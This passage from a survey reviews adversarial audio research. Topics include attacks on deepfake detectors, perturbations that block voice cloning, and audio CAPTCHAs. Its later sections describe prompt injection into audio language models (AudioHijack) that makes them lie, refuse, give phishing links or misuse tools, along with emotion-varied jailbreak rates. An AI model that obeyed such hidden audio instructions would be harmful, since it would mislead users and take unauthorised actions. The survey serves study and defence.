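Random noise reduced the raw-waveform detectors almost to guessing. Of the six detectors, it pushed three below an AUC of 0.5 and left the other three at 0.66 or higher. Projected gradient descent reversed the classifications of all six, lowering each one's average AUC to 0.29 or less.

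The spectrogram results are unreliable. On the 2024 ASVspoof data, each of the six detectors has exactly the same AUC and EER under all four gradient attacks, which is very unlikely for attacks that work so differently. Some entries are impossible. One lists an EER of 22% with an AUC of 0.57, but that EER implies an AUC of at least 0.78², or about 0.61.

It is also unclear how audible the attacks were. Uddin and colleagues tried pitch shifts of up to an octave and perturbations of up to 0.2 of full scale, but measured sound quality at only one setting for each attack, usually the mildest. They don't state which settings produced the AUC figures.

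The detectors performed poorly even without an attack. On the 2024 ASVspoof data, which they had not trained on, raw-waveform detectors had an average AUC of 0.58 and spectrogram-based ones had 0.62. That dataset is hard partly by design. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first in the series to include adversarial attacks.

As a defence, Uddin and colleagues retrained two raw-waveform detectors and two spectrogram detectors on attacked recordings. Under attack, the average AUC recovered to 0.76 for the raw-waveform pair and 0.83 for the spectrogram pair. Before the attacks, they had averaged 0.805 and 0.885, so the defence restored most of the lost performance. However, the retraining used the same kinds of attack as the test, so these figures don't show how the detectors would perform against a new kind.

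### Fakes that need no perturbation

Everyday audio processing can also fool a commercial detector. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) searched for sequences of changes, such as compression, noise and echoes, that make the detector of their company, Resemble AI, miss fake speech. Some sequences reliably changed the detector's classification while keeping the speech intelligible and the speaker recognisable. The company uses these sequences to retrain the detector.

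An attacker can also build the evasion into the synthesiser. Cui, Salvi and colleagues (2026), in *Detector-Guided Vocoder Training for Adversarial Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, fine-tuned a vocoder, the part that produces the waveform, with this loss:

loss = vocoder's usual loss − 0.05 · log(1 − D(x))

where D(x) is the detector's estimate of the probability that the speech x is synthetic. The gradient passes through the detector, as in an ordinary white-box attack, but it changes the vocoder's parameters rather than one recording. Everything the vocoder produces afterwards is harder to detect, with no extra computation. The table shows the detectors' equal error rates:

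| Vocoder trained to fool | RawNet2 | TSSD | AASIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0.9% |
| RawNet2 | 39.1% | 38.3% | 21.1% |
| RawNet2 and TSSD | 43.9% | 43.3% | 23.3% |

The vocoder's training did not use AASIST, so the effect transfers to a detector outside that training. The speech also scored closer to real recordings on an automatic measure, perhaps because removing the traces that a detector uses also removes some audible flaws.

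These detectors may have been unusually easy to fool because the only synthetic speech in their training data came from the original vocoder. Fine-tuning the vocoder without the detector's guidance might also have made them less accurate by changing the vocoder's characteristic traces, but Cui and colleagues did not test this.

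## Perturbations that protect a speaker's privacy

A speaker can try to prevent voice cloning by adding a perturbation to a recording before publishing it, whereas a fake-speech detector can only catch a cloned voice after someone has made it. Similar perturbations can keep machines from transcribing speech or identifying the speaker, while people still understand the words.

Privacy perturbations use the same mathematics as attacks, but they are designed to fool models that could compromise the speaker's privacy by extracting the words or the speaker's name. The person who adds δ is the *protector*, and the opponent is an eavesdropper or someone trying to clone the voice.

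Aloufi, Haddadi and Boyle (2022) point out in *On-Device Voice Authentication with Paralinguistic Privacy* that a voice can also reveal emotion, stress, age and physical condition. They propose filtering out this information on the user's own device. Such filtering usually changes how the voice sounds, whereas a perturbation is meant to leave it nearly unchanged for listeners.

### Hiding a patient's words and identity

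Pitch, pauses and speaking rate can show signs of dementia, so clinics may share recordings for automatic diagnosis. In July 2026, three researchers at the University of Massachusetts Lowell tried to keep these signs while corrupting the transcript and hiding the speaker's identity (*Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation*).

The method starts with a false transcript that replaces the patient's nouns and verbs but keeps the hesitations. Projected gradient descent then alters the recording over 100 steps to lower wav2vec 2.0's CTC loss for this text. No sample may change by more than 0.01 of full scale, or about 328 on the 16-bit scale.

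To protect the rhythm and pitch, the program smooths the perturbation at every step. It averages δ over patches of five samples and adds up the averages:

cₖ = m₀u₀ + m₁u₁ + … + mₖuₖ

where uᵢ is the average of patch i, and mᵢ is 1 inside a keyword and 0 elsewhere. The program adds this running total, clipped to the cap, to the recording. Patch averages of 0.002, 0.003 and −0.001 give totals of 0.002, 0.005 and 0.004. The total then stays at 0.004 until the next keyword, which is a constant offset that people can't hear.

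A second stage hides identity in the features that the diagnosis uses. It combines a 192-number speaker embedding with four measurements: average pitch, average loudness, number of pauses and articulation rate. A network learns to compress them with this loss:

loss = ½ · error in the four measurements + ½ · speaker classification loss

The program reverses the gradient of the speaker loss before it reaches the compressing layers, which trains them to make speakers harder to tell apart. It then adds random noise to the 80% of the compressed values that carry the least information about the four measurements. This stage does not protect against an eavesdropper who intercepts the recording itself.

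The researchers used 552 recordings of people describing a picture, 309 from people with Alzheimer's disease and 243 from healthy people. The table includes F1 scores, which combine the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

| Goal | Measure | Original | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt the transcript | Whisper's word error rate | not reported | 100% |
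| Hide the speaker | F1 for naming the speaker | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Hide the speaker | Equal error rate | 53% | 54% |
| Keep the diagnosis | F1 for detecting dementia | 0.83 | 0.79 |

The transcript result looks strong because the researchers did not use Whisper to compute the perturbation. However, the perturbation was loud, with a signal-to-noise ratio of −7 dB for healthy speakers and −12 dB for patients, although the inaudible offset may account for part of this. Much simpler methods did nearly as well. White noise gave a word error rate of 92% and a dementia score of 0.75, and masking three frequency bands gave 98% and 0.77.

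The study describes the Whisper test as simulating a human eavesdropper, but no human listeners took part. An automatic measure of intelligibility gave scores of 0.76 for patients and 0.84 for healthy speakers, out of a maximum of 1, so an eavesdropper could probably still follow much of the speech.

The identity results are weak evidence of protection. The equal error rate was 53% on the original recordings, which is no better than guessing, so the test couldn't verify speakers even before the protection was applied. The study also reports two F1 scores for identifying protected speakers, 0.22 and 0.0033, with no explanation of the difference.

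Some signs of dementia remained detectable, since the best classifier reached an area under the curve of 0.87 on protected speech. The F1 score of 0.79 is less impressive, because a classifier that labelled everyone as ill would score about 0.72. The published precision and recall imply a test set with only 38 dementia recordings, so the drop in F1 from 0.83 to 0.79 may be due to just two or three people. The researchers did not test whether an eavesdropper could clean the audio or retrain a recogniser on protected speech.

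### Making a voice hard to clone

Aloufi and colleagues cloned the voices of 20 volunteers from about two minutes of speech each. Alexa, Google Assistant and Siri accepted commands in the cloned voices 70% to 95% of the time, depending on the command.

A typical cloning model uses an encoder g to turn a recording into a speaker embedding, and then generates any text in the voice that the embedding describes. Yu, Zhai and Zhang (2023), in *AntiFake*, move this embedding away from the speaker's own:

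maximise D(g(x + δ), g(x)) − α · M(δ)

where D is the distance between the embeddings, M measures how audible the perturbation is, and α sets the balance between them. A very large distance can make the cloning model produce silence or whistling, which would alert the cloner. AntiFake therefore either aims for a set distance or moves the embedding towards another real speaker's.

Cloning models often compute embeddings for short segments and combine them, so a few segments that still sound like the speaker can keep the combined embedding close to the speaker's original one. AntiFake therefore gives the most weight to the segments whose embeddings have changed least.

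The protector doesn't know which model the cloner will use, so AntiFake adds up the losses of four different encoders. On ElevenLabs, a commercial service whose encoder is secret, perturbations computed on all four encoders stopped 98% of the clones from passing speaker verification, compared with at most 17% for perturbations computed on a single encoder. Using all four also lowered the sound quality, from an automatic rating of about 3.8 out of 5 to 3.4.

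With AntiFake's protection, at least 98% of the clones that had previously passed a verifier no longer did, across all five cloning systems tested. Four of the systems were open-source and used encoders that overlap with AntiFake's, so the fifth, ElevenLabs, is the best test against an unknown model. In a separate test, 24 people transcribed the protected speech correctly but rated its quality 3.5 out of 5, so the protection was probably audible.

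*Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, October 2026), a successor to AntiFake, limits the perturbation at every frequency in every frame and cuts it back to that limit after each step, instead of penalising audible changes. Sounds below the masking threshold can be raised as far as the threshold, while audible sounds can change only slightly. Protecting a clip takes 1 to 4 seconds, compared with 38 to 58 seconds for AntiFake's usual 1,000 steps.

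One verifier rejected at least 95% of the clones from three open models, but only 66% from a fourth. On ElevenLabs, the average rejection rate was 72%, compared with 82% for AntiFake, but the protected recordings had a much better automatic quality rating (3.4 versus 2.3). Xu doesn't report how many ElevenLabs clones the verifiers rejected without any protection, so the perturbation may not have caused all of these rejections.

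### Audio CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that websites use to keep out automated programs. Blind users need an audio version, in which they typically type a few characters they hear, but speech recognisers have become good at solving these. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues (2022), in *Attacks as Defenses*, looked for an attack that could prevent recognisers from transcribing the characters.

Carlini and Wagner's attack was unsuitable for protecting privacy because it transfers poorly to other recognisers. Google's recogniser still returned text that sounded close to the original words, and a program can easily correct errors such as "too" for "two". An earlier attack called Kenansville transferred well. It deletes the weakest frequencies. People hardly notice the change, but it leaves gaps that are rare in recognisers' training data. However, adding faint noise fills the gaps and often restores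 the correct transcript.

Abdullah and colleagues therefore combined three steps:

1. Set all frequencies below a certain strength to zero.
2. Cut the strongest frequencies down to a common ceiling. The peaks stay at the same pitches, so people can still recognise the speech sounds, but adding noise can't restore the peaks' original shape.
3. Add noise and run a recogniser. Repeat with different ceilings to find the mildest change that makes it return no text at all.

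Clips made this way against Microsoft Azure's recogniser also produced empty transcripts from Google (93% of clips), IBM (97%) and Wit.ai (81%). Even if Wit.ai got every remaining character right, it would solve a six-character CAPTCHA about once in 21,000 attempts ((1 − 0.81)⁶), assuming that success on one character doesn't make success on the next more likely. People transcribed the clips more accurately than Google's reCAPTCHA clips.

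Abdullah and colleagues also expect retraining to fail. The first step deletes different frequencies from each recording, even when two recordings are of the same word, and in earlier experiments, models trained on such audio became less accurate.

Websites still use audio CAPTCHAs that machines can solve. *Robust CAPTCHA Using Audio Illusions in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ding, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven types in use. Audio language models solved 42% on average, and speech recognisers paired with GPT-4o solved 50%. People passed only 62% on their first try.

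Their replacement reduces speech to a few sine waves that follow its main frequencies. Users hear a normal clip and pick the sine-wave version that matches it. All 63 participants passed on the first try, and none of the models did. However, the models date from 2025 or earlier, and Ding and colleagues did not test a model trained on sine-wave speech, which an attacker could produce in unlimited amounts.

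### The protector has to move first

A speaker can't change a recording that someone has already downloaded, whereas a website can replace a broken CAPTCHA the next day. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) made this objection to tools that perturb photographs. The protector has to commit to a perturbation before the person collecting the data does anything, and that person can then adapt to it, whereas in an ordinary attack the developer commits to a model first and the attacker adapts.

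Someone who collects protected photographs can run the public protection tool on other photographs and train a model to treat the original and altered versions alike. The collector can also wait for a newer model that the protection does not fool. Fawkes, a photo protection tool with more than 500,000 downloads, came out in July 2020 and did not work against a face recognition model released in March 2021.

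The objection applies to voices too. Let x + δ be the protected recording, p a method of cleaning audio and M a cloning model. The protector needs M(p(x + δ)) to sound like someone else for every p and M that becomes available during the time the speaker's voice stays recognisable, whereas the cloner needs only one combination that works and can check by listening to the result.

A protection that later fails can do more harm than no protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues worry that people who trust the tool may publish pictures they would otherwise have kept offline.

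### Does the protection survive?

Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *De-AntiFake*, tested three kinds of protection on 25 speakers and up to six cloning models. They compared AudioPure, which uses a diffusion model to add noise and then remove it, with their own method, which adds a second model to restore lost detail. The table shows how many clones two speaker verifiers accepted:

| Protection | No cleaning | AudioPure | Two-stage cleaning |
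|---|---|---|---|
| AntiFake | 15–16% | 40–45% | 66–76% |
| AttackVC | 11% | 73–78% | 75–86% |
| VoiceGuard | 4% | 66–71% | 72–83% |

Attackers could also partly overcome the protection by waiting for newer cloning models. Without any cleaning, the verifiers accepted at most 6% of the clones that four older models made from speech protected by AntiFake, but 33% to 46% of those made by two newer models, OpenVoice V2 and SeedVC.

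Yu and colleagues found AntiFake fairly robust to four simple operations, such as filtering and resampling, and argued that stronger cleaning would ruin the clone. The two-stage method undermines that argument, because its clones had an automatic quality rating of 3.36, almost the same as the 3.42 for clones of unprotected speech. Xu's protection also withstood the four operations, with a rejection rate of at least 91%, but Xu did not test it against a diffusion model.

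Protectors can try to adapt as well. Fan and colleagues computed new perturbations with the cleaning method built into the optimisation, but a verifier still accepted more than 80% of the cleaned clones. The result doesn't rule out better protection, because they could only approximate the gradient through the full cleaning process and tested only one type of protection and one cloning model.

Anonymisation software replaces the voice in a recording with an artificial one, but an attacker may still identify the speaker by running recordings of known speakers through the same software and comparing the results with the anonymised recording. In *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026), Panariello, Bai and colleagues perturb the recordings an attacker could use, such as clips on social media, so that the software turns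 them into largely unintelligible speech.

The protection raised the attacker's equal error rate from 14% to 45%, where 50% means complete privacy. Cleaning the speech with AudioPure left the rate at 20% to 22%, still above the original 14%. DAP, a diffusion model trained on speech with adversarial perturbations, removed almost all of the protection unless the perturbation was very strong. None of these voice studies retrained a cloning model on protected speech, and the DAP test is the closest they come to it.

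Panariello and colleagues reply that protection still forces an attacker to use considerable computing power to run a diffusion model. That may deter someone who wants to identify thousands of speakers, but it is less of an obstacle to a criminal who wants to clone one voice, particularly since Fan and colleagues have published their code.

Others hope to make perturbations harder to remove. *MUTE* (2026) aims to stop software from animating a face to match a stolen voice recording. It puts the perturbation where the speech is strongest, so that removing it would also damage the speech. *MUTE* reports that the protection survives WavePurifier, another diffusion method. In Fan and colleagues' tests, however, WavePurifier was much weaker than two-stage cleaning, and only 29% to 30% of AntiFake clones were accepted after its use.

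Ning Zhang, one of AntiFake's developers, expects the general strategy to keep working even if the engineering has to change. "AI remains vulnerable to adversarial perturbations," Zhang said in WashU Engineering's *Defending your voice against deepfakes*. Improved perturbations could protect new recordings, but not those a cloner already has. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that future cleaning methods could defeat AntiFake, and advise people to limit how much of their speech is publicly available.

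## Attacks on audio language models

An *audio language model* is a large language model that takes audio as input and answers in text or speech, whereas the systems in the earlier sections output a transcript, a label or a score. A user can give it a recording of a meeting and ask for a summary, or talk to it. Some of these models can also search the web, download files or send email, so an altered recording can cause harmful actions as well as wrong answers.

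### How audio enters a language model

Older voice assistants link a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. The language model receives only a transcript, so an attacker can manipulate it by making the recogniser produce a wrong transcript. Newer systems pass the sound itself to the language model. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three designs.

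In a *discrete-token* model, an encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a list of numbers, its features. The model then finds the most similar entry in a fixed codebook and keeps only that entry's number, which the language model handles like a word. SpeechGPT has 1,000 of these audio tokens, and GLM-4-Voice has more than 16,000. In a *continuous-feature* model, an adapter network converts the features, without a codebook, into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for words. A *hybrid* model, such as Kimi-Audio, combines tokens and continuous features.

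A codebook removes some perturbations and magnifies others. Suppose a feature is a single number, 0.40, and the nearest codebook entries are 0.3 and 0.6. The program picks 0.3. The halfway point is 0.45, so raising the feature to 0.44 has no effect, but raising it to 0.46 switches the token. Because most small changes don't alter the token, the attacker also has no useful gradient.

### Steering an open-ended answer

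An untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as the label changes. An audio language model can express the same answer in many ways, so an attack that changes a word or two of the output may leave its meaning intact. The answer also depends on the user's request, the developer's instructions and the words the model has already generated.

An attacker can exploit this last dependence with a perturbation that makes the answer begin with a chosen sentence, because the rest will usually follow from it. For example, an answer that starts with "I'm unable to hear the audio" is unlikely to continue with a summary of the recording. If the answer starts with a tool command, the surrounding software may carry it out.

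This is a form of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is only supposed to process. In speech, instructions are especially hard to tell apart from material to analyse, because a recording can contain the user's request, the material, or both. Other attacks, called *jailbreaks*, try to make a model produce content its developers have forbidden.

### AudioHijack

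Chen and colleagues' AudioHijack attack appeared in April 2026. The attacker controls only a recording, such as an online video, a song or their own voice in a meeting, which the victim plays or uploads to an assistant. The attacker can't see or change the victim's request, but needs the parameters of the target model or a closely related one.

The researchers had to overcome three difficulties. For models with discrete tokens, they replaced the abrupt choice of token with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. To cope with unknown requests, they averaged the loss over many sample requests, much as other attackers average over simulated rooms:

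minimise 𝔼_c[ℓ(x′, c, r)]

Here x′ is the altered recording, c is a request, and r is the response the attacker wants. Attacks tended to fail when the model gave more weight to the request than to the recording, so the researchers also rewarded attention to the recording. In a test on Mistral's Voxtral Mini, clips computed for a single request worked on 18% to 65% of other requests, while clips computed for many requests worked on at least 77%.

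To address the third difficulty, audibility, AudioHijack shapes the perturbation to resemble room echoes, which a listener might take for part of the recording. Chen and colleagues reported a signal-to-noise ratio of 29 to 30 dB, but they measured it against a copy of the original with ordinary reverberation already added, so the figure leaves out most of the audible change. They ran no listening test, so their claim that the attack is imperceptible is unproven.

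### Results on 13 models

Chen and colleagues attacked 13 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. For each model, they made ten 15-second clips, one for each target response, and tried every clip with 100 new requests. In the target responses, the model claimed that it couldn't hear, refused the request, stated a falsehood, gave a phishing link or adopted a persona. Average success rates for these five behaviours ranged from 84% to 94%. The 13,000 trials used only 130 clips, so they are stronger evidence that one clip can work with many requests than that any recording can be used for the attack.

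The attack made three models that can use tools search the web, download files and email calendar entries. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96%, the same range Chen and colleagues report for the whole study. The email attack was the least successful. It worked only 59% of the time on Voxtral Mini, which often asked the user to confirm before sending the message.

SpeechGPT was the exception among the 13 models, with attack success rates of 15% to 42%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its small set of audio tokens, which gives the attacker fewer possible inputs. SpeechGPT differs from the other models in many other ways, so confirming this explanation would require a test that changes only the number of tokens.

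The attack succeeded less often in longer recordings. On the smallest model, altering 15 seconds of audio succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute recording and 58% of the time in a ten-minute recording. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%.

### Microsoft and Mistral voice agents

Chen and colleagues then sent clips to three commercial voice agents. For each behaviour, they chose 50 trials, each pairing a clip with a request, that had already succeeded on their own copies of Phi-4-Multimodal or Voxtral Mini. The success rates for all trials would probably be lower than these:

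| Behaviour the attacker wanted | Microsoft Phi-4-Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that it can't hear | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Give a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Adopt a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The results show that keeping an agent's exact tool instructions secret offers little protection. They don't show that an attacker could control a model whose parameters are secret, because two of these agents run the same models as the researchers' copies or close versions of them. Voxtral Small is a harder test because it has the same audio encoder as Voxtral Mini but a different, larger language model.

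Chen and colleagues reported the weaknesses to Microsoft and Mistral, with example attacks. They used placeholder links and addresses in their tests, and have released their code and data.

### Defences against AudioHijack

Warning the model about hidden instructions, with examples, lowered the success rates of most attacks by less than seven percentage points. Asking the model to check whether its answer matched the request caught only 28% of attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of normal answers. This check almost never caught refusals or false claims that the model could not process audio, since both look like ordinary answers.

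Detectors that hid part of the audio from the model, or distorted the recording and looked for a change in the output, were also too inaccurate to rely on. But a detector that measured the model's attention found 93% of the attacks, and 98% of its alarms were correct.

A much smaller share of alarms would be correct in normal use, because attacks would be much rarer than in the test. If the test contained equal numbers of normal and altered clips, the detector raised a false alarm on about 1.9% of normal clips. At that rate, with one attack per 1,000 recordings, only about one alarm in 21 would be correct. An attacker who knows about the detector can also draw less attention to the recording. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the detector found only 69% of the attacks, while the attack's success rate fell by at most ten percentage points.

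### Attacking only the encoder

Companies can combine a public audio encoder with a secret language model. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (Ziv, Lapid and Sipper, 2025) tests whether the encoder alone gives an attacker enough information to attack the combined system. Its target, Qwen2-Audio, uses the encoder of Whisper-large-v3.

Ziv and colleagues synthesised a spoken command and recorded the encoder's features for it. They then looked for a universal perturbation that makes the features of any speech similar to those of the command, frame by frame. Chen and colleagues had rejected matching audio features to a written instruction, because models represent sound and text too differently. Ziv and colleagues avoid this problem by matching speech to a spoken command.

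Ziv and colleagues tested each perturbation on three sets of 1,000 clips that they had not used to compute it. Average success rates were 73% for "Hey Qwen", 93% for "Unlock the door" and 92% for "I will delete your data". Random noise with the same peak limit never worked. The limit was 2% of full scale, the same as for the sound that silences Whisper. The researchers did not test whether listeners noticed the perturbations.

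Ziv and colleagues counted an attack as successful if Qwen2-Audio's transcription matched the command. A successful attack shows that the encoder can pass false words to the language model, but not that the model would act on them. Leaving the language model out of the search made each step 3.7 times as fast and halved the memory needed, but they did not compare success rates with and without the language model.

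In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026) also attacked Qwen2-Audio's encoder, but only to disrupt transcription. A single noise signal computed on 100 clips raised the word error rate on 2,000 other clips to 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength.

In a separate attack that used the whole model, Qwen2-Audio output the chosen command in all ten runs when given a noise that had been played from a laptop and recorded on an iPhone. The runs differed in the random choices made during text generation, so they are weak evidence of how reliably the noise survives playback. An instruction to ignore background noise didn't stop the model from outputting "Hey Qwen", but compressing the recording with a neural codec did.

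### Attacking speech tokenizers

*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, November 2026) describes an attack on systems whose parameters the attacker doesn't have. The paper uses "speech tokenizer" for encoders that produce continuous features as well as those that produce tokens. The attack adds noise that pushes the features of several public encoders away from those of the original speech, and it penalizes noise above the masking threshold.

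The attack raised Qwen2-Audio's word error rate on English speech from 3% to 97%. Qwen2-Audio was a fairly easy target because its encoder is based on Whisper, and Zhang and colleagues used a Whisper encoder, among others, to compute the perturbation. Google's Gemini 3 Flash is a better test of transfer because its encoder is secret. Its error rate on Chinese speech reached 81%. In a separate test with 100 questions about audio, the attack lowered four models' average quality score, as judged by another language model, from 7.6 to 5.5.

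The perturbation was easy to hear, with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 16 to 18 dB. Twenty listeners rated the sound quality at 3 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues compare the noise to that of a café and claim only that the recording stays usable. Loudness doesn't explain the errors, because slightly louder random noise raised the average error rate of nine speech recognisers on one set of English clips from 2.5% to only 3.4%, while the attack raised it to 61%.

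Zhang and colleagues also built a hardened tokenizer, ROSETok. They trained it to reconstruct clean speech from noisy speech and to keep its features close to those that Whisper produces for the clean version. They then trained it further on 2,000 attacked clips. To test it, they connected it to a small language model that had to recognise the intention behind spoken commands. Higher scores are better:

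| Tokenizer | Clean speech | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| ROSETok, before training on attacks | 93.0 | 92.9 | 62.4 |
| ROSETok, after training on attacks | 92.7 | 89.3 | 77.9 |

StableToken's scores show that a tokenizer can withstand random noise and still fail under attack. The most encouraging result is ROSETok's score of 62.4 before training on any attacked clips. Its score of 77.9 after that training is weaker evidence, because the test used the same attack as the training. Zhang and colleagues did not compute a new attack against ROSETok itself, and the language model had 135 million parameters, far fewer than the models AudioHijack targeted.

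### Changing the sound of a video

A model that also receives video could, in principle, use the images to correct for misleading sound. In *SOUNDBREAK* (January 2026), Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues tested this by altering only the soundtrack. For each attack, they computed a single perturbation to use across many videos and counted how often it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

On VideoLLaMA2, the strongest attack changed 96% of the correct answers to multiple-choice questions, cutting accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9%. The pictures and questions stayed the same. An attack on the audio encoder alone changed 89% of the correct answers.

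These perturbations are much too loud to hide. They had about four times the power of the original soundtrack in the 96% attack and about 1.5 times in the encoder attack. But a third attack was even louder and changed only 10% of the answers, so loudness alone can't explain the attacks' success.

The effect also depended on the kind of video. The 96% attack changed only 14% of correct answers about musical performances. An encoder attack computed on music videos changed 89% of the answers about music but only 2% of those on the original test.

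### Making a model speak without end

*Never Stop Speaking* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, August 2026) describes an attack meant to waste the computing power of whoever runs the model. Like the attack that prolongs Whisper's transcripts, it makes the token that ends the output less likely. It is white-box and needs a new perturbation for every recording.

Cheng and colleagues capped every answer at 1,024 tokens. Depending on the model, 83% to 87% of the altered recordings produced answers that reached this limit, and the average answer was four to five times its normal length. The added audio was mostly silence, and the words stayed much the same. No audio sample in the recordings changed by more than about 3 steps on the 16-bit scale, which makes this by far the quietest of these attacks, but MP3 compression weakened it.

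The method combines several losses, but its success depends mostly on suppressing the end token. Without the loss that does this, the success rate on one model fell from 84% to 12%. An attack that only suppressed the end token succeeded 77% to 80% of the time. The experiment capped the length of answers, so it doesn't show how long the models would have continued. An operator could limit the damage with a similar cap or by ending answers after a long silence.

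### Where transfer fails

Precise control rarely transfers between models with different encoders. When Cheng and colleagues tried their perturbations on another model, only 7% to 13% of the answers reached the limit. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that AudioHijack transfers poorly between model families.

A shared encoder helps attacks transfer between models, but the language model also affects whether they work. Clips made for Voxtral Mini often made Voxtral Small refuse a request, but seldom made it give an exact web address. Ziv and colleagues suggest that their attack could threaten any product that reuses the same encoder, but they tested only Qwen2-Audio. Given the Voxtral results, such attacks might transfer only partly.

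Hussain and colleagues report transfer rates below 5% between audio-video models, but their attack changed only 4% to 10% of answers even on the model it was made for, so there was little effect to transfer. Their encoder comparison is more informative. The perturbation reduced the similarity between original and altered features to 0.50 on VideoLLaMA2's encoder, but only to 0.70 and 0.75 on the encoders of two Qwen models.

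Zhang and colleagues' success against Gemini 3 Flash fits the pattern seen with speech recognisers, where untargeted attacks transfer more easily than targeted ones.

### The speaker's emotion and unsafe answers

A model's safety can also vary without a computed perturbation. In October 2025, Feng, Liu and colleagues measured whether a speaker's emotion changes how often models give unsafe answers to harmful requests (*Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations*).

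One study used a speech synthesiser to turn 520 written requests into 8,320 recordings. Each request had 16 versions with the same words and voice. One was neutral, and the other 15 covered five emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness) at low, medium and high intensity. At least three people had to agree on the emotion and intensity of each emotional recording. The study then used GPT-4o to judge whether ten models' answers followed the request and gave harmful information.

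The rate of unsafe answers varied far more between models than between emotions within a single model. Qwen2.5-Omni answered less than 0.4% of requests unsafely in every emotion, whereas the larger version of SALMONN did so for 71% to 81%, depending on the emotion. No single emotion was the most dangerous for all models. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the unsafe rate was 2.8% with anger and 4.8% with disgust.

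To study intensity, Feng and colleagues took the non-neutral emotion with the highest unsafe rate for each model:

| Model and emotion | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio, sad | 2.3% | 3.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni, sad | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio, fearful | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| SALMONN 7B, happy | 34.6% | 29.0% | 32.9% |
| SALMONN 13B, disgusted | 88.1% | 72.3% | 82.7% |
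| Typhoon-audio, angry | 71.0% | 74.2% | 70.2% |
| SpeechGPT, sad | 15.6% | 17.7% | 15.8% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6, angry | 3.5% | 3.7% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, disgusted | 2.7% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, disgusted | 3.3% | 6.2% | 5.0% |

Medium emotional intensity was worst for five of the ten models, and Feng and colleagues conclude that moderate emotion often poses the greatest risk. The evidence for this is weak. If intensity had no effect, medium would still be worst for at least five of nine models about 14% of the time, leaving out Qwen2.5-Omni because of a tie. Some differences are also tiny. For DeSTA2.5-Audio, medium and low intensity differ by one answer out of 520.

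The largest differences do not follow this pattern. SALMONN 13B was safest at medium intensity, and MiniCPM-o 2.6 gave 88 unsafe answers to very angry requests but 19 to moderately angry ones. A safety test that uses only calm speech could miss a weakness like this.

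## Interactive tools and software libraries

Researchers have released code for many of these attacks, but running it usually takes programming skills and a graphics card. *ADAGIO* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool for attacking a speech recogniser, applying a defence and hearing the result without writing code. The tool is meant to help researchers and practitioners understand attacks and build better defences, and its developers describe it as the first of its kind. The name stands for "Adversarial Defense for Audio in a Gadget with Interactive Operations".

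### Inside ADAGIO

ADAGIO has four parts. The user works in an interface that shows each recording as a card with a waveform and a transcript. The other three parts run on a server: a recogniser (Mozilla's DeepSpeech), an attack generator, and a defence module that compresses audio. A request travels between them in three steps:

1. The interface uploads the recording over HTTP, the usual protocol for web pages. It sends the user's instruction through a websocket, a connection that stays open so that either side can send a message at any time.
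2. The server puts the instruction in a job queue, which starts the right module.
3. When the module finishes, the server sends a message back through the websocket and the interface shows the new result. Any new audio travels over HTTP.

In the paper's example, a user uploads a recording of a sentence that ends with the name "joanna", and DeepSpeech transcribes it. The user then chooses Carlini and Wagner's attack from a menu and enters a target transcript that ends with "marissa" instead. The server runs 100 steps of the attack and updates DeepSpeech's transcript on the screen after each one.

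The user can click a badge marked "Original" to hear the unaltered recording and see its transcript, or click anywhere on a waveform to play the sound from that point. She then applies MP3 compression, and the transcript ends with "joanna" again. She can add more cards to try other recordings.

Das and colleagues say the attack runs in real time, but the user probably has to wait a little. Carlini and Wagner needed about an hour for up to 5,000 steps, and at that speed 100 steps would take 72 seconds.

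So few steps may be enough only for easy targets, such as swapping one name for another. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, a set of results from a test bed for attacks and defences, reports word error rates of 63%, 20% and 11% for a masked attack on DeepSpeech 2 whose first stage ran for 100, 200 and 400 steps respectively. The rates were evidently measured against the attacker's text, so a lower rate means a closer match to what the attacker wanted.

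### What compression removed

To test compression as a defence, Das and colleagues used the first 100 test clips of Common Voice, as Carlini and Wagner had. They attacked each clip five times, with target phrases picked at random from the dataset. They then compressed the 500 altered clips in two formats, MP3 and Adaptive Multi-Rate (AMR), which was developed for speech, and ran DeepSpeech on the results. Both formats discard sounds that people are unlikely to notice, and Das and colleagues expected them to discard the perturbation too.

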